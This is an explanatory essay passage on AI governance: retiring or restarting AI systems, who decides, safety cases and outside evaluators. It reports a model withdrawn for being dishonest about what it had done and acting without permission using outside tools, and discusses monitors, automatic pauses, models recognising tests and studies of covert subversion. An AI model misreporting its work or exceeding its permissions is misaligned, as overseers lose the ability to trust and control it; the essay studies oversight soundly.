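Some versions should not return to service at all. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account, in which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was less honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's baseline in this case was the predecessor model.

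The decision was relatively easy because the predecessor was available and users lost only an upgrade. Withdrawing a system that people depend on is harder, since something has to replace it. If the postal company's staff pay 3 per cent of false claims when they work without the agent, an agent that pays 2 per cent is safer than the staff who would replace it, even though it fails a 1 per cent limit. The company might then keep using the agent with a cap on payments while looking for something better. Retiring the agent is better when it can do harm that no restriction would contain, or when the team can't find the cause and each repair lasts only until the next update.

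A model's faults can persist after that version is retired. OpenAI hopes to use the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra for further training, so later models may share whatever the base contributed to the two problems. Every model built on it should therefore have to pass both tests before release. A retired agent also leaves behind things such as working passwords, scheduled payments, and memories that its successor may inherit. The company should close these down as carefully as it would restore them.

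### Who decides

The people who decide to stop a system need not be the ones who decide to restart it. Stopping is urgent. For example, when OpenAI's monitoring system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. No outside body could reliably respond that fast. A restart can usually wait longer, and the people who want the system back have the most to gain from interpreting the evidence generously.

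Developers have reasonable grounds for making both decisions themselves. They know the system, hold the logs, can change the model when a test fails, and may be unwilling or unable to share confidential material. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the responsibility within the company. It names a Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee as the deciding bodies, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. This partly separates the engineers from the decision, though everyone involved still answers to the same company.

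A developer can make its judgement easier to check by writing a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the refund agent, the main claim might be that it can pay refunds of up to €20 without approval. Supporting claims, each with evidence, would cover its memory, passwords and response to false claims. A reader who doubts the conclusion can then look for a weak step in the argument.

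Three days before it resumed training in October, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the accompanying guidelines include tamper-proof records of what agents did, monitoring that can pause a run automatically, and limits that block a run if models too often recognise that they are being tested. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need a separate argument before giving the model to staff or customers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also notes that research settings differ from the settings where customers use its models, so the October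 restart is little evidence of whether a released product has recovered.

The main argument for outside evaluators is that the developer benefits from returning the system to service quickly. Axios notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public while they disagreed about pausing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, with the state's attorney general alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. A court has yet to test those claims, but the conflict of interest exists whether or not they are true. Outsiders also find things that insiders miss, as the METR and Redwood review did.

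On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

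Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

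The amount of access matters because an evaluator who sees only what the developer selects can check the developer's argument but may never find what that argument leaves out. Timing also matters, because a four-month study can't settle whether to restart after an 11-day pause, and a report published after the restart can't prevent a bad decision. For the most dangerous systems, a developer could agree on the restart conditions with an evaluator before any incident and give the evaluator standing access to the logs. During the pause, the evaluator would then only have to check whether the results meet those conditions. The postal company could make the same arrangement with an outside auditor, who would have to sign off before the refund agent's daily limit goes above €500.
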